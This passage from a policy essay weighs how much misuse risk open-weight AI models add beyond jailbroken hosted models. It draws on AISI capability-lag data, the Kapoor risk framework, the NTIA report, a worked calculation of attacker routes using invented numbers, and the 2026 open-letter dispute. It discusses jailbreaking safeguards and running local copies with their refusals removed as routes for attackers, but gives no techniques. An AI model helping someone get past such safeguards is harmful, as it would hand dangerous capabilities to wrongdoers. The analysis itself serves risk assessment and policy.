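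Many people who give up so easily would probably never have carried out an attack. But jailbreaking is a separate skill from those a crime requires. A trained microbiologist may have no idea how to get past a classifier, and the hacker in Addis Ababa broke into 14 companies with little technical skill of his own. A safeguard that screens people by jailbreaking skill will therefore stop some dangerous people as well as many harmless ones.

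Nobody knows how many users download a model after a company blocks their requests. The company can count those requests, but it can't see whether the user then lost interest, went to another company or downloaded a model.

### When the extra ability matters

The third premise has the best support. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares open-weight models with earlier hosted models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

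A wrongdoer gains from a more capable model only if the task is hard enough to need it. Uren thinks the Addis Ababa hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. This is Uren's judgement, not a test result, but it is plausible for simple attacks on poorly protected companies. Uren also says open-weight models can't yet run a whole campaign unaided, so an attacker with a harder target would still be worse off without the hosted model.

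The open-weight models' lower price partly makes up for the difference. According to AISI, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts help when success is partly luck, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and somebody running an uncensored copy would pay for hardware instead.

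### Comparing like with like

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out how much risk open-weight models add to one kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much of this misuse already happens without open-weight models.
3. Find out what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
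4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those protections.
5. Consider how easily society could develop new protections.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right about the dangers they described, but they did not by themselves show that open-weight models made those dangers worse.

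The framework's creators warn against assuming that hosted models are safer, and want researchers to examine how well their safeguards work. Anyone who claims that local copies add nothing must also show that those safeguards fail for the people and the misuse in question.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about two examples, one of which is the automated search for software flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at this with open-weight models. A company can monitor its hosted model for such searches but may not be able to tell attackers from defenders, so an attacker might gain little by moving to a local copy.

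The other example is fake sexual images of real people. Abusers could already make these with Photoshop, but an open-weight image model can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. Developers of hosted image models can enforce rules against making such images. By early 2024 there were several documented cases of harm. Casper and colleagues later reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. For this kind of misuse, the argument that local copies add little is wrong.

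Later in 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reported to the White House on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of three sources: comparable hosted models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. The last comparison makes sense for an agency deciding what to do about future releases, since it can't recall old ones.

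But small increases compound, which is also the weakness of Moonshot's release rule. As a hypothetical example, if ten successive releases each raised the danger by 5%, together they would raise it by 63%.

NTIA also wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. If a wrongdoer can get the same dangerous help from a jailbroken hosted model and a local copy, the copy's marginal risk is zero, but the danger from each may still be unacceptable.

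The comparison with search engines has become less reassuring since then. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. The UK AI Security Institute has since asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). For instance, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group did. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the result suggests that web search is no longer a fair substitute for a model in this field. How much an unrestricted local copy adds therefore depends largely on how well hosted models' safeguards work.

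In 2024 NTIA said that researchers poorly understood how different safeguards compared, and that those on closed models might give significant extra protection. It called the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The agency therefore recommended collecting evidence and keeping the option of restricting some weights later. It wanted the government to track the capability lag, among other things, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

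### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how the same two models can give opposite answers for different people. Every number in it is invented. For one person with one task:

value of the hosted route = chance of a jailbreak × chance of finishing before being stopped × ability

value of the local route = chance of obtaining and running the model × ability

If the local copy's value is higher than the hosted model's, it adds the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. In the table, the hosted model has an ability of 1 and the local copy has an ability of 0.6.

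| Person and subject | Hosted route | Local route | Local copy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, well-defended subject | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.215 |
| Expert, well-defended subject | 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0 |
| Novice, thinly defended subject | 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0 |

The novice who wants help with a well-defended subject gains a lot from the local copy, even if they have only a 40% chance of getting it to run. That chance would have to fall to about 4% before the copy added nothing. A published jailbreak could change the result more easily. If it raised the novice's chance of success from 5% to 50%, the hosted route would be worth 0.25, slightly more than the local one, until the company patched the jailbreak.

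The expert's two routes are so close that a small change would reverse the result. If better monitoring reduced the chance of finishing from 0.7 to 0.65, the hosted route would be worth 0.585 and the local copy would be the better choice. The local copy would also be the better choice if the local model improved from 0.6 to 0.65. But open-weight models don't improve steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek, which narrowed the gap with hosted models, with Meta's Llama 4, which did worse than people expected.

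For the novice on a weakly defended subject, the local copy would add nothing even if it were as capable as the hosted model, because 0.4 × 1 is far below 0.90. If the company starts to defend this subject as well as it defends biology, the hosted route is worth 0.025 and the local copy adds 0.215.

Better hosted safeguards therefore increase what local copies add, but the safeguards are still worth having. In this example, they reduce the novice's best option from 0.90 to 0.24, though without local copies it would have fallen to 0.025.

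### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that people choose one route and stay with it. If they instead try the hosted model first and switch to the local copy only when that fails, the copy then adds something in every case. The expert fails with the hosted model 37% of the time, so the copy adds 0.37 × 0.60, or about 0.22, to the expert's chance of success. By the same method, it adds about 0.23 for the novice on the well-defended subject and 0.02 for the other novice. These figures assume that the failed attempt leaves them no worse off and doesn't alert anybody.

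People can also use both routes for one task, as in the ransomware experiment described earlier. The calculation assigns almost no value to a weak local copy used only for the step a hosted model refuses.

Treating ability as a fraction is also crude. Weapon instructions that are 60% right may be useless, while a local model may write a scam email as well as any criminal needs. For the scam email, both models should have an ability of 1. The expert's local route is then worth 1 and the hosted route is still worth 0.63, so the local copy adds 0.37, whereas the table showed no gain.

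The calculation doesn't include privacy or the number of people involved. An offender who fears prison may prefer a local copy worth 0.60 to a monitored account worth 0.63, or even to one worth much more. Adding 0.215 for each novice also matters much more if thousands of novices have serious intentions than if almost none do.

Supporters of open weights often praise the features that hosted models lack. The benefits AISI lists include that organisations can run the models privately, adapt them to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. Wrongdoers can use all of these too. If open weights give honest users things they can't get from a hosted model, it is hard to argue that they give dishonest users nothing new.

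### Do local copies make hosted safeguards pointless?

Some people make the reverse argument, that safeguards on hosted models only annoy honest customers if anyone can download a capable model and remove its refusals. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi describes people who respond to each strong Chinese release by telling American companies to take down their classifiers. He thinks they would accept a risk of catastrophe to get rid of a nuisance. He also disputes that the Chinese models have caught up, and estimated in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best hosted models and more likely six.

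Uren argues the case more carefully. He wrote after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. He expects that everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He therefore argues that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and put more effort into securing their own and private companies' systems.

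This reverse argument conflicts with the one about jailbreaks. For one person and one task, let L be the value of a local copy, H the value of the hosted model with its safeguards, and U the value the hosted model would have without them. Safeguards can't make the model more useful to a wrongdoer, so H is no greater than U. If local copies add nothing, L is no greater than H. If local copies make the safeguards pointless, L must be at least as great as U, because otherwise removing the safeguards would give the wrongdoer something better than the local copy. Together these give:

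U ≤ L ≤ H ≤ U

All three values must then be equal. Somebody who makes both arguments about the same person and task is therefore committed to two further claims, that the hosted safeguards stop nothing and that the local copy is as useful as the unprotected hosted model. The second claim also contradicts the premise that hosted models are more capable, unless the task doesn't need the extra ability. ("Little" and "pointless" are vaguer than "nothing", so in practice the three values need only be close.)

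Both arguments may hold for the hacker in Addis Ababa. Hosted safeguards hardly slowed him down, and if Uren is right about Qwen 3.6, a local model would have worked just as well for him. The technique that led to the suspension of Fable 5 is a similar case, since Anthropic said weaker models could do the same work.

But these cases don't justify removing safeguards from biology or the hardest cyberattacks. In the worked example, a hosted model without safeguards would be worth 1 to everyone. Removing them would therefore raise the value of the expert's best option from 0.63 to 1, and of the novice's best option on the well-defended subject from 0.24 to 1, even though both can already use a local copy.

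### The open letter of July 2026

The American dispute over open weights intensified in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, objected. Both companies sell access to hosted models, so they stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

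Two days later, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter supporting open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that it had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

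In the letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models of similar ability to the advanced AI criminals already use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults more easily in a model they can inspect. They add that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", because people can breach or misuse such models and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

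That last point is close to the first premise of the jailbreak argument, and the evidence supports it. But it doesn't imply that open-weight models add little risk, and the signatories don't claim that it does. They call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and acknowledge that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They claim that the benefits, including those to defenders, outweigh the risks.

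Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposes banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which some American officials were reportedly considering. He argues that such a ban would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

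He disagrees with the signatories about safety. He argues that open weights may not make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access may help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for less capable ones. To measure what an open-weight model adds, the tests will have to include versions without refusals.

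Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, who wrote that the list of companies that hadn't signed was far more interesting than the list of those that had. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to the other side too. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and many other signatories host these models or build products on them. Commercial interests may explain the companies' positions, but they don't show which side is right about biology.

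The two sides disagree most sharply about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before anyone can download the model. Two years earlier, NTIA had warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after the model had already been released.

### What developers cannot undo

Casper and colleagues stress that open-weight models can spread quickly and irreversibly. The jailbreak argument leaves this out because it compares the two routes at a single moment. Suppose a developer publishes weights when the expert in the worked example gets 0.63 from the hosted model and 0.60 from a local copy. An assessor would then find that the release adds nothing. If the hosting company later improves its safeguards and halves the expert's chance of a jailbreak, the hosted route falls to 0.315, and the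 unchanged local copy now adds 0.285. Anyone who uses weak hosted safeguards to justify a release is therefore assuming that they will stay weak.

But a permanent copy can become less dangerous over time. When software companies fix the flaws that an old model can find, the model becomes less useful to attackers. The open letter's signatories expect defenders with access to similar models to speed up this work. If Amodei is right that biological defences take years to build, a copy that is dangerous in biology could remain useful to an attacker for much longer. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason for caution about models that could help with biological weapons than about those good at finding software flaws.

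Developers can also delay publishing the weights, a step they can't reverse. One way is staged deployment, in which they first give people partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and then decide whether to publish. Casper and colleagues include it among the methods that need more research. The drawback is that researchers and businesses have to do without the model in the meantime.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly argues that the lag between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare with the best hosted models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It calls the release of weights with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but doesn't call for a ban. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag was six to ten months for models released in 2025 and had shrunk to four to seven months in 2026. In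 April 2026, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had ever measured, and it could not say whether open-weight models would repeat them as quickly.

Defenders lose this head start if criminals can jailbreak a new hosted model on the day of its release. A company can limit who has an account instead of relying on refusals and classifiers. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models to find and fix security flaws, according to The Next Web. Organisations outside such a programme still benefit when its members fix widely used software, but they can't search their own systems with the same models until access widens.
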